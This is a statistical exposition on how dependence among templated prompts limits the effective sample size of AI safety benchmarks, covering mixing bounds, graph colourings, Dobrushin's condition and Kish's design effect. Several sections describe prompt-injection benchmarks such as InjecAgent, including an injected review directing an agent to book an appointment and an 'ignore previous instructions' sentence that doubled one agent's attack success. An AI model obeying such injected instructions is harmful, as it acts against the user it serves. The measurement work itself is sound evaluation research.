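Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, applied i.i.d. theory to such sequences using an idea that goes back to Sergei Bernstein in the 1920s. The proof divides the n items into 2μ consecutive blocks of a items each and keeps every second block, which leaves at least a items between any two of the μ kept blocks. It then replaces the kept blocks, one at a time, with blocks that have the same distribution but are independent of the rest. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most β(a), and μ − 1 replacements make all the blocks independent. The probability that a statement holds for the real blocks therefore differs from its probability for independent blocks by at most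 (μ − 1)β(a).

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) used this argument in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* to prove the first Rademacher bounds for dependent data. They keep both halves of the blocks. If the gap between population and observed error rates is large on the whole sequence, it must be at least as large on one of the two halves, so they bound the probability of a large gap on each half and add the two bounds. Within a half, the proof treats each block as one observation, as the template-level proof treats each template.

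With R_μ(F) for the Rademacher complexity of the class on μ independent items, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

p(f) ≤ p̂(f) + 2R_μ(F) + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The bound requires that the blocks fill the sequence, so 2μa = n, and that δ, the total allowance for error, be greater than 2(μ − 1)β(a), the part used by treating the blocks as independent. The second condition fails if the blocks are too short, but lengthening them leaves fewer observations.

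### Fifty templates, five blocks

The table applies the bound to the red-teamer's prompts at δ = 0.05 for a single model fixed in advance, so the complexity term is zero.

| Prompts | Block length a | Blocks per half μ | 2(μ − 1)β(a) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1.4 | none: exceeds δ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2 | 0.000005 | 0.96 |
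| 10,000 | 200 | 25 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

With blocks of 100, a model that fails on 5% of the 1,000 prompts has an upper bound of 86% on its population error rate. The best permitted block length lowers the bound only to 75%, which is still too loose to be useful in practice. If the model came from a tuned class, the complexity term would be as large as for a sample of four or five items.

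The template-level bound is much tighter on the same prompts if someone has recorded where the template switches. Because the runs vary in length, the effective count falls from about 50 to about 26, which gives a one-sided margin of 0.24. Blocking needs about ten times as many prompts to reach that margin.

The loss comes from cutting the sequence without regard to the switches. A typical run lasts 20 prompts, but the gaps must be long enough that there is little chance of any run spanning one. Half the sequence then serves as gaps for the other half. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, point out that dividing the sample size by the block length k is right only in the worst case, where each data point appears k times. When near-copies of a prompt come in runs of 20, that worst case is realistic at k = 20 but not at k = 100.

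Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives a formula for the number of blocks when the source alternates at random between two states, such as calm and crisis. If g is the sum of the two switching probabilities and C is one divided by the long-run share of the rarer state, the number is at least

n·g / (ln(nC) + 2).

For 1,000 observations, two equally common states and g = 0.05, this is about 5, although the source changes state about 25 times. The count is on the high side because it includes adjacent blocks with no gap between them.

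### A benchmark has no natural order

The red-teamer's prompts have a real order, but a benchmark is a set of prompts. A model that answers each one in a fresh conversation gets the same error rate in any order, but the mixing coefficients change with the order. They also describe a sequence that could continue indefinitely, so anyone who applies them to a benchmark has to imagine how the list would continue.

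Suppose that the builders draw 50 templates and shuffle the prompts. A natural way to extend the list indefinitely is to give each new item one of those 50 templates at random. Two items then share a template with probability 1/50, whether they are neighbours or 900 places apart. The dependence never fades, because the first few hundred prompts show which templates the builders drew, and later prompts can use only those templates.

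*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) calculates the coefficient for this kind of sequence, in which one of several sources is chosen at random and then generates everything. If each source is mixing on its own and source i has probability πᵢ, then β(k) never falls below Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ), however large k is. With two equally likely sources, this lower limit is 1/2. Here every possible set of 50 templates is a source, and a large supply of templates gives so many possible sets that the limit is almost 1, the largest value β can take. The condition on δ therefore fails for any number of blocks above one.

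Shalizi and Kontorovich avoid the difficulty by arguing that the target should be a learner's long-run error on the continuation of the observed sequence, rather than its average error over sources it will never encounter. For that target, the i.i.d. guarantee holds with no increase in sample size. Pestov's earlier guarantee for shuffled sequences, in *Predictive PAC learnability* (2010), required halving the permitted error and multiplying the permitted failure probability by that error, which makes the required sample at least four times as large. In a templated benchmark, Shalizi and Kontorovich's target is p̄, the error rate on new variants of the same 50 templates, so their guarantee doesn't cover new templates.

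Keeping the prompts in file order, with each template's 20 variants in a single run, doesn't help either. If the list always starts at the beginning of a run, it is not stationary, because the 20th and 21st items always come from different templates while the 19th and 20th never do. Starting at a random point within a run makes it stationary, but it never mixes. After two runs, an observer knows where every later run will begin, whereas beforehand the 20 possible positions were equally likely, so β(k) stays at 0.95 at any distance beyond a run.

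This failure arises because β(k) covers every event in the future of the sequence, including ones unrelated to the error rate the tester is measuring. Knowing where a run starts doesn't help predict whether the model will fail on it, and the average over 50 independent templates is as accurate as before.

One could try to remove the order from the definition by comparing any two sets of items that are at least k places apart, even if they alternate along the sequence. Bradley (2005) reports in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions* that for stationary sequences this stricter coefficient tends to zero only if items beyond some fixed distance are completely independent. This excludes dependence that fades gradually, the case that mixing was designed for. The condition then only specifies which items are independent of each other, and for templates a list of groups is a more direct way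 to do that.

### Estimating the coefficients

Even for a sequence with a real order, the bound requires a value for β(a). McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, complained that researchers never tested mixing assumptions and had no method for estimating the coefficients. They proposed the first estimator that works from a single sequence. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, could not verify some of the main claims in that line of work. Their own estimators converge to the sum of the β coefficients for any stationary sequence that doesn't split into separate sources, but the guarantee applies only in the limit of an infinitely long sequence. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, solved the problem they had left open for φ-mixing,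 a stricter kind of mixing that considers the worst past instead of the average one, but that guarantee also applies only in the limit.

A tester with 1,000 prompts needs an error bar on β(a), and getting one requires stronger assumptions. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, assume a Markov process, whose next value depends on the past only through the present value, and whose dependence fades exponentially. If the process has finitely many states, the expected error of their estimate is of the order of ln(n)/√n. For n = 1,000 this is about 0.2, ignoring constants, which is too coarse to confirm that β(100) is below 0.00625, as the bound with five blocks requires. A value derived from the way the prompts were made, like 0.95^k, is far more useful, but someone who knows the switching rule could probably also have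 recorded the switches.

### Bounds that drop stationarity or the loss of sample size

*Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2016) drops the original bound's assumption of stationarity. Its bound for β-mixing sequences adds a discrepancy term, which measures how much a model's expected error at the observed positions can differ from its expected error at the position of interest, so the bound shrinks only if that difference does.

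This extension covers the file-order benchmark with a fixed start. Every item taken alone has the same distribution, so the discrepancy is zero, and items 20 places apart never share a template, so β(20) is also zero. Blocks of 20 then give μ = 25 and, with Mohri and Rostamizadeh's constants, a margin of 0.27, compared with a one-sided template-level margin of 0.17. Blocking is usable here only because the tester knows where the templates begin and end, and it still discards half of them as gaps.

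Kuznetsov and Mohri also show that a general guarantee about fresh sequences needs some mixing condition. In their counterexample, a fair coin selects one of two labelled examples, which then repeats forever. For any learning algorithm, they can choose the two examples so that, at arbitrarily large sample sizes, its error exceeds the best possible by at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/8. This sequence corresponds to a benchmark with one template and unlimited identical variants. The theorem shows that learning can fail on sequences that don't mix, not that it always does. The equal-length runs with a random start, for example, don't mix but are harmless.

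*Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2017) gives a forecasting bound that has no mixing condition and uses the full length of the sequence. The same kind of example is a reason for care with this bound. Suppose a series of zeros and ones almost never changes within 1,000 steps, though each value is equally common in the long run. Two forecasts, "always 0" and "always 1", are each wrong half the time on average over fresh series, but one of them almost certainly makes no errors on the observed series. The gap between that forecast's observed and average error rates is 1/2, while the complexity term for the two forecasts is only about 0.025. A bound of this form can therefore hold for the continuation of the observed series, but not for fresh ones.

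*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) still assumes stationarity but does not multiply the required sample size by the mixing time τ, the distance at which items become nearly independent. For φ-mixing sequences, τ only reduces n to n − τ and adds a coefficient φ(τ). In the red-teamer example with τ = 100 and scores between 0 and 1, the terms for dependence and chance total about 0.015, compared with a margin of 0.81 from blocking.

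The other two terms of Maurer's bound can be large. The first is the model's highest score on any observed item, rather than its average, so a single failure makes the bound trivial unless the tester uses an extension that sets aside a few outliers. The second multiplies the distance between each item and the nearest item at least τ places earlier by how fast a model's score can change with distance. This term is small only if the data are simple enough for the sample to come close to everything that could appear. Prompts suit it poorly, since Zhou and colleagues found requests that were safe in one wording and unsafe in another, and a prompt from a new template may be far from anything in the sample. Maurer also describes mixing times as hard to determine even for Markov chains with finitely many states, and as a matter of "educated guesses" for continuous ones.

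Ziemann and colleagues start from a different weakness. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's total, which is k times the range of one item, so it loses a factor of k even if the items are in fact independent. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the total, which is large only if the items in a block really do move together. For independent blocks of k items whose centred scores never exceed 1 in size, with V for the variance of a block's total, they give the one-sided margin

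2√( (V/k) · ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4k ln(1/δ) / (3n).

With the 50 templates as blocks and a true error rate of 5%, this is 0.10 if the variants of a template fail independently and 0.19 if they always fail together. Hoeffding's template-level margin is 0.17 in both cases. The second term, 0.08, doesn't depend on the correlation and shrinks only with more templates. The calculation also assumes the tester knows the variance.

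Their main theorem extends this advantage to models chosen by minimising squared error on β-mixing data. Once the sample is large enough, slow mixing affects only a small added term. The theorem needs a stationary sequence that mixes fast enough, and a class of models that is either convex or contains the correct prediction rule. It also assumes that no model's error is small on average but huge on rare inputs. The theorem bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best in its class, not a benchmark's population error rate, though its use of the variance carries over to that problem.

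### Agent runs and logged traffic

Mixing suits an evaluation in which the data arrive in a real order and old events lose their influence. *TeamTR* (2026), which concerns training teams of language-model agents, treats groups of prompts as independent in its main analysis. It also includes a blocking bound, which is needed only if the trainer cuts several groups from one long stream of the agents' own activity. In that case, the paper keeps groups far enough apart for β to be small and counts only those. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) uses a related coefficient, called τ-mixing, to do something similar for reinforcement learning, where each state follows from the previous one.

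Mixing bounds may suit the successive turns of a long agent run, for example when a tester wants to know how often an agent takes a forbidden action over thousands of steps. The tester would still need to check that dependence between turns fades over time and that the process is stationary. An agent that keeps its whole history in context can be affected at turn 900 by an instruction it read at turn 3, in which case the dependence doesn't fade. A run that moves from planning to execution isn't stationary. If the tester can start many separate runs, it is safer to treat each run as a cluster and apply the template-level bound, which allows any dependence within a run.

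Mixing bounds suit logged traffic from real users better. A jailbreak that spreads online produces a burst of similar prompts and then dies out, and nobody has labelled which prompts copied which. Logs are also long enough to tolerate the smaller effective sample size that blocking causes. If requests followed the red-teamer's switching rule, a million of them would give a margin of 3.1 percentage points, as in the last row of the table. However, a jailbreak that stays in use for weeks requires much longer blocks, and one that never disappears violates the mixing assumption.

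A log also describes only the period it covers. Poudel shows that if crises make up a share π of the logged period and a share π′ of the future period, the expected error changes by exactly (π′ − π)(R₁ − R₀), where R₁ and R₀ are the error rates in crisis and in calm. For example, if a model fails on 20% of requests during attack campaigns and on 2% otherwise, and campaigns grow from 10% of the log to 30% of later traffic, the failure rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. This increase is larger than the whole margin for a million requests. In 25 years of stock-index data, Poudel found that a penalty based on this mismatch tracked the change in error well once the future share of crises was known, but could not be estimated reliably beforehand.

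## Do dependency graphs or weak-influence conditions give a better bound?

A dependency graph requires only a record of which items share a source, not an ordering of the items. It has one node per item and an edge between any two items that may be dependent, so groups of items with no edge between them are independent. When templates are separate, the resulting bound is never better than the template-level one. It helps with crossed designs, where the whole benchmark counts as one observation in the template-level bound. Unlike either of these bounds, weak-influence conditions take the strength of the dependence into account, and they give a smaller margin if the variants of a template are only slightly correlated.

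### Colouring the items

Zhang and Amini favour graphs because it is usually much easier to tell whether two data points are dependent than to measure how strongly they depend on each other. To get a bound from the graph, we give it a proper colouring, in which no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. All the items of one colour are then independent of each other. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours a proper colouring can use.

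The fractional chromatic number, χ_f, is sometimes smaller than the number of colours a proper colouring needs. To define it, give each set of independent items a weight, so that for every item the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. χ_f is the smallest possible total weight. Suppose that five prompts each combine two of five jailbreak techniques, in a ring, so that each prompt shares a technique with each of its two neighbours. A proper colouring needs three colours. There are five pairs of non-neighbouring prompts, and each prompt is in two of them, so a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives a total of 2.5.

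*Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) defines the same number, χ_f, using a randomly chosen set of independent items. χ_f is the smallest k for which the set can be chosen so that every item has at least a 1/k chance of being included. If every item is equally likely to be included, the largest possible average size of the set is therefore n/χ_f.

This ratio replaces the number of items in an inequality from 2004 by Janson, in *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*. For scores between 0 and 1, the case that *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) covers with a new proof, it gives

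P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² · n/χ_f).

In the usual example, the original proof splits the items into 20 colours. The first colour contains the first variant of each of the 50 templates, the second contains the second variant, and so on. The observed error rate is the average of the 20 colours' error rates, each calculated from 50 independent items. Because the exponential function is convex, the expectation of exp(s × the observed error rate) is at most the average of the corresponding expectations for the 20 colours. Hoeffding's argument then applies to each colour separately, so dependence between colours doesn't matter and the proof needs no union bound over them.

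In 2005, Usunier, Amini and Gallinari, in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, extended this idea to models chosen after seeing the results. If C₁, C₂, … are the independent sets and w₁, w₂, … their weights, the fractional Rademacher complexity of a class F is

R*(F) = (1/n) E[ Σⱼ wⱼ · sup over f in F of Σ_{i in Cⱼ} σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

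p(f) ≤ p̂(f) + 2R*(F) + √( χ_f ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

If the ordinary complexity of the class on k independent items is at most M/√k, then R*(F) is at most M√(χ_f/n), so n/χ_f again replaces n.

In the test with 50 prompts copied 20 times, the bound correctly rules nothing out. Each colour contains one copy of every prompt, and the formula uses the best-matching block list for each colour separately, so the signs of the copies never cancel and R*(F) is 1/2.

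### Separate templates

Computing χ_f is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, quote two limits that often determine it. χ_f is at least the size of the largest group of items that are all joined to each other, and at most one more than the largest number of neighbours that any item has. With 20 variants per template, both limits are 20, so χ_f is 20. The 1,000 items therefore count as 50, and the margin for a fixed model is 0.19, as in the template-level bound.

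For a tuned model, the template-level bound is at least as tight. Its complexity term is computed by averaging over each template's variants and then taking the best match to the signs, whereas R*(F) takes a separate best match in each colour. For the class of all models that fail exactly one variant of each template, the template-level complexity is zero. But within any one colour, some model in the class matches each possible string of signs, so R*(F) is 1/2 and the graph bound is trivial.

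Templates of unequal size make the graph bound worse even for a fixed model. In the benchmark with 49 templates of 10 variants and one of 510, the large template needs 510 colours, so the count is 1,000/510, or about 2, compared with 3.8 from the template-level formula. An independent set can contain only one of the 510 variants, so each has at most a 1/510 chance of being drawn. Since every item must have the same chance, the random draw also has to leave out the small templates nearly all the time. Most of the loss comes from the last line of the proof, where Zhang and Amini simplify a sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Stopping one line earlier would give a count of about 3.1.

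### A grid of tasks and instructions

Crossed designs are common in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for a user. Suppose the testers combine 20 user tasks with 50 injected instructions to make 1,000 items. An edge joins two items if they share a task or an instruction. The 50 items that share a task are all joined to each other, so the graph needs at least 50 colours. Fifty are also enough, because we can number the tasks and instructions and colour each item by the remainder when its instruction number minus its task number is divided by 50. Each colour then contains 20 items, all with different tasks and different instructions. The effective sample size is therefore 20, the smaller side of the 20-by-50 grid, which gives a margin of 0.30.

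Without more information, no bound can give an effective sample size above 20. If the model's behaviour depends only on the user task, then all 50 items for a task have the same result, and the benchmark contains exactly 20 independent observations.

Usunier and colleagues analysed the same structure in ranking, where a system should place relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Each training item pairs one of n₊ relevant documents with one of n₋ irrelevant documents, so the pairs form a grid, and their bound depends on the smaller of n₊ and n₋. An earlier analysis had suggested a rate of 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. For a 20 by 50 grid, that rate corresponds to an effective sample size of 14, roughly what McDiarmid's inequality also gives if we treat the tasks and instructions as the independent draws. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (2026) reports a gain of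 the same kind. In its example, the outputs fall into groups of D that share one underlying variable, and using Janson's inequality instead of Azuma's, a relative of McDiarmid's, improves the exponent by a factor of order √D.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a real benchmark with this design. In one of its items, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. The benchmark combines each of 17 user cases with each of 62 attacker instructions, making a grid of 1,054 items. *SecInfer* (2025), which tests a defence against prompt injection, describes InjecAgent as 1,000 examples and doesn't mention the grid. It also uses AgentDojo, another benchmark that pairs each user task with several injected instructions.

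Under the graph bound, InjecAgent's items count as 17 independent items. A GPT-4 agent carried out the attack in 24% of all the items. If the items were independent, the population rate would be between 19% and 28%, but the graph bound allows anything up to 57%. Neither interval accounts for the invalid outputs that Zhan and colleagues exclude from the rate. The graph bound is probably too cautious here, because some of the variation comes from the 62 attack instructions. The agent obeyed 15% of those that harm the user directly and 32% of those that steal data.

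| Benchmark | χ_f | Graph count | Template-level count | Graph margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 templates, 20 variants each | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 25 templates with 30 variants, 25 with 10 | 30 | 33 | 40 | 0.24 |
| 49 templates with 10 variants, 1 with 510 | 510 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| 20 tasks × 50 instructions | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| InjecAgent, 17 × 62 | 62 | 17 | 1 | 0.33 |

The limit also applies to an incomplete grid. MLCommons v0.5 has only 32 templates, so the largest must cover at least 1/32 of its prompts, and the effective sample size under this bound is at most 32.

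### Treating the grid as an array

Statisticians have also studied grids directly, as exchangeable arrays. An array is separately exchangeable if shuffling its rows, or its columns, leaves its joint distribution unchanged. This holds if the builders drew the tasks and the instructions at random. This approach also requires that items sharing neither a row nor a column be independent.

In *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019), Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch prove uniform convergence for such arrays under the same restrictions on the class of models as for independent data. Their symmetrisation lemma makes the exchange step valid when observations share sources. The error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of rows or columns, not the number of cells. In their study of international trade, where each observation is a pair of countries, far fewer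 explanatory variables were significant once they accounted for dependence between pairs that share a country. *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays* (2020) covers lists of models that grow with the sample. Both papers give large-sample results, and neither gives an error margin for a grid with only 20 rows.

For a single model, there is an exact formula for the variance. With N tasks and T instructions,

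Var(p̂) = σ_R²/N + σ_C²/T + σ_I²/(NT),

where σ_R² is the part of an item's variance due to the task, σ_C² the part due to the instruction, and σ_I² the rest. Suppose that on the 20 by 50 grid, tasks account for 10% of the variance, instructions for 30%, and particular combinations for 60%. The error rate then has the same variance as one from 86 independent items, over four times the graph count.

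*Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that turning this variance into a confidence interval is harder than it looks. Suppose that tasks and instructions each come in two equally common kinds, and the model fails exactly when the kinds match. Every task and every instruction then has the same average failure rate, and the error in p̂ is proportional to the product of two random imbalances, one among the tasks and one among the instructions. This product doesn't follow a normal distribution, even on a very large grid. A 99% interval based on the normal distribution would miss the true failure rate about 3% of the time.

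They match each task at random with a different instruction and average the results. One matching is a sample of 20 independent items, just like one colour in the graph. Averaging several matchings recovers some of the lost precision, and the normal approximation holds as long as the number of matchings grows more slowly than the smaller side of the grid. With the variance shares above, four matchings are as precise as 47 independent items, and the full grid is as precise as 86.

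### An edge counts in full

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies*, point out that graph bounds are loose when dependence is weak, because an edge shows only whether two items are dependent, not how strongly. In the benchmark with 50 templates, the graph bound gives an effective sample size of 50 whether the correlation between variants is 0.01 or 1. At 0.01, the observed error rate is as precise as one from about 840 independent items.

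A shared author weakens the bound most. If one person wrote all 50 templates and their style has any effect on the model, an edge joins every pair of items. The graph then needs 1,000 colours and the effective sample size falls to 1, even if the effect is too small to detect. The testers can't delete the weak edges, because the proof requires items of the same colour to be exactly independent.

InjecAgent has an edge of this kind in its second setting, where every attacker instruction follows the same sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The sentence raised the attack success rate from 24% to 47% against the GPT-4 agent, but lowered it from 11% to 3% against an agent based on Claude 2. Another sentence might have had quite different effects. The count is still 17 for the success rate with this particular sentence, but it is 1 for the success rate with attack sentences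 in general.

Janson also proved versions of the inequality that give tighter bounds when each item has a small variance, as it does when failures are rare. These versions use the variance of each item but not the correlation between items, so the number of colours matters as much as before. Abélès and colleagues let dependence fade with distance along the graph. This could suit house prices, which are most similar for nearby houses, but the variants of a template are all one step apart, so the dependence between them has no distance over which to fade.

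### Dobrushin's condition

A condition from statistical physics, introduced by Roland Dobrushin in 1968, does take into account how strongly items depend on each other. The influence of item j on item i is the largest change in the probability of failure on i when the result on j changes and the results on all other items stay fixed, taken over all possible results on those other items. The Dobrushin coefficient, α, is the largest total influence that any one item receives from all the others, and the condition is that α is less than 1.

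Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, use it for data from networks, which have no natural order either. One of their examples is a group of voters who keep revising their choice of party in the light of their friends' choices. For a fixed model's error rate, the inequality that they build on becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −(1 − α)nε²/2 ).

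This is Hoeffding's inequality with n(1 − α)/4 in place of n. The factor of 4 is a loss even for independent items.

We can apply the voter model to a template with 20 variants that pull one another toward the same outcome. Let xᵢ be +1 if the model fails on variant i and −1 if it passes, and let the probability of a pattern of results be proportional to

exp( b · Σ xᵢxⱼ ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of variants and b is the strength of the pull. At b = 0, the results are independent coin flips. One variant has the most influence on another when the other 18 are evenly split, and its influence is then tanh(b), so α = 19 tanh(b). The table applies this to 50 independent templates.

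| α | Correlation ρ | Count n(1 − α)/4 | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 125 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 12.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.25 | none | none |

The bound beats the template-level margin of 0.19 only if the correlation is below 0.13. At a correlation of 0.25 it gives no guarantee, although the error rate is still as precise as one from about 176 independent items. If a template makes the model refuse every variant or comply with every one, the variants influence each other very strongly, and α is close to 19. Dagan and colleagues stress that the threshold of 1 matters, because a distribution with α only slightly above it can be extremely dependent. In this example, any fixed α above 1 would make even a very large cluster lean towards refusal or compliance.

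Variants of a real template are alike because they share the template's failure rate, not because they influence each other. If failure rates across templates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, then α = 19ρ/(1 + 18ρ). This is below 1 unless the variants always agree, so the condition holds far more often than in the voter model. The bound is still weaker than the template-level one once ρ exceeds 0.17. Because two clusters with the same correlation can have different values of α, measuring the correlation isn't enough to apply the bound. Testers can't easily measure α directly either, since it depends on how a variant behaves when the other variants' results are split in the way that makes it most sensitive, and that split may never occur in the data.

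The weak-influence condition is most useful for a weak effect that touches every item, such as an author's style. If each of the 1,000 items has an influence of 0.0005 on every other, the correlation between any two items is only about 0.001 and α is 0.5. The margin is then 0.12, while the graph bound is uninformative. If there is also strong dependence within templates, each template can be treated as a single variable and the condition applied between templates, but with 50 templates and α = 0.5 between them, the margin is 0.54.

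### Tuned models under weak influence

Dagan and colleagues prove two results for models chosen using the data. The first requires only Dobrushin's condition. It shows that some algorithm whose output depends on a small subset of the examples can come within ε of the best error rate in the class, using as many examples as it would need if they were independent, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers only that algorithm, so a developer who tunes a filter in some other way needs uniform convergence, which Dagan and colleagues could not prove from Dobrushin's condition alone.

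Their second result does give uniform convergence, under a stricter condition. It replaces each influence with a log-influence, which compares ratios of probabilities instead of differences, and requires the resulting coefficient to be below 1/2. The threshold of 1/2 comes from the coin flips in the exchange step, which are no longer independent given the two shuffled benchmarks when items are dependent. Dagan and colleagues show that the log-influence between two flips is at most twice that between the two items, because the real and the ghost benchmark each contribute once. If the coefficient for the items is below 1/2, the flips therefore satisfy Dobrushin's condition. In the voter model, this allows a correlation of up to about 0.05.

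The second result has a more basic problem with templated prompts. For a fixed model, the condition applies to the model's pass-or-fail results, but for a class of models it applies to the prompts themselves. The theorem assumes that every combination of prompts has a positive probability. This assumption fails if items 1 and 2 always come from the same template, because a benchmark in which they come from different templates has probability zero. The theorem then doesn't apply, however weakly each model's results are correlated, so a developer who has tuned a filter on the benchmark still has to count templates rather than prompts.

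## How does correlation within a template reduce the effective number of items?

Dobrushin's condition accounts for the strength of dependence, but testers can rarely check it. The variance of the observed error rate is easier to calculate. Dependence between a template's variants affects this variance only through their correlation, ρ, so a simple formula gives the number of independent items that a benchmark is equivalent to. That number indicates the typical size of the error in the estimated rate. A guarantee that holds for any number of templates needs an extra term, which adding variants cannot reduce.

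### The variance of a sum

Let σ² be the variance of a model's score on one item, which is p(1 − p) for pass-or-fail scores. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A template with m variants has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its number of failures has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent templates have no covariance with each other, so their variances simply add up. Dividing the total by n² gives

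Var(p̂) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For n independent items the variance would be σ²/n. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named the factor in brackets the design effect in *Survey Sampling* (1965). Survey organisations often interview several households in one area to save on travel, much as benchmark builders write several variants of a template to save on writing. Kish also divided the sample size by the design effect to get the effective sample size:

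n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 50 templates with 20 variants each, n_eff is 1,000 if ρ = 0 and 50 if ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the benchmark is equivalent to about 149 independent items, and a normal confidence interval is 2.6 times as wide as one calculated by assuming i.i.d. items. Even a weak correlation matters because the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1, which is 19 here, so ρ = 0.05 is enough to reduce n_eff to 513.

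The formula needs a different m if templates vary in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with several texts by the same writer, follows Kish in using the average cluster size as an approximation. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, assume that all items have the same variance and all pairs within a cluster have the same correlation. For an unweighted average, their result replaces m with Σmⱼ²/n, which gives large clusters more weight. With 25 templates of 30 variants and 25 of 10, m is 25 instead of the average of 20, and at ρ = 0.3 the effective size is 122 instead of 149. With 49 templates of 10 variants and one of 510, m is 265 and the effective size is about 12.

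### Why adding variants stops helping

As m, the number of items per template, grows, the design effect grows almost in proportion, so the effective sample size levels off. It cannot exceed J/ρ, the number of templates divided by the correlation. The table gives the effective sample size for 50 templates.

| Variants per template | Prompts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
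| 5 | 250 | 179 | 114 | 66 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 149 | 70 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 459 | 163 | 71 |
| No limit | No limit | 500 | 167 | 71 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula the other way round, for people's ratings of model answers. It cautiously treats all the ratings as one cluster and finds that reaching an effective size of n₀ takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) ratings, a number that becomes infinite when n₀ρ reaches 1. For J templates, the same algebra gives the number of variants that each one needs:

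m = n₀(1 − ρ) / (J − n₀ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, raising the effective sample size from 149 to 160 requires 56 variants of every template, which adds 1,800 prompts. Adding four new templates with 20 variants each would raise it slightly more, with only 80 additional prompts.

Variants are still worth writing if they take much less work than templates. If devising a template takes as much work as writing c variants, writing about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) variants of each template achieves a given precision with the least work. For c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about 7 variants.

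### Estimating ρ

Suppose each template has its own failure rate and its variants fail independently at that rate. Then ρ is the variance of the templates' failure rates divided by the total variance, p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. If p is 5%, a ρ of 0.3 means the templates' rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

The usual estimate compares the variation between templates with the variation within them. Let B be m times the sample variance of the template averages, and let W be the average of the sample variances within templates. The estimate, as given in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, is

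ρ̂ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W).

This estimator comes from the analysis of variance, which statisticians developed for continuous measurements. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health survey in Tanzania, reports that the estimator also performs well for yes-or-no outcomes.

We can apply it to the two patterns of failure from the start, each with 50 failures in 1,000 prompts. If the model fails on all 20 variants of two templates and 10 variants of a third, ρ̂ is 0.89 and the effective size is 56. If it fails on exactly one variant of every template, ρ̂ is −1/19. The design effect is then zero and the effective size is infinite, which is an absurd measure of what the testers know. Chance would rarely spread failures that evenly, and a cautious tester would replace a negative estimate with zero.

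The estimate is also too low on average, which makes the effective size look too large. Software can introduce the opposite error. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives a formula for ρ that replaces the variance within clusters with π²/3. This ρ describes the log-odds of failure and is generally larger than the correlation between the scores themselves, especially when failures are rare, so it does not belong in the design effect for an error rate.

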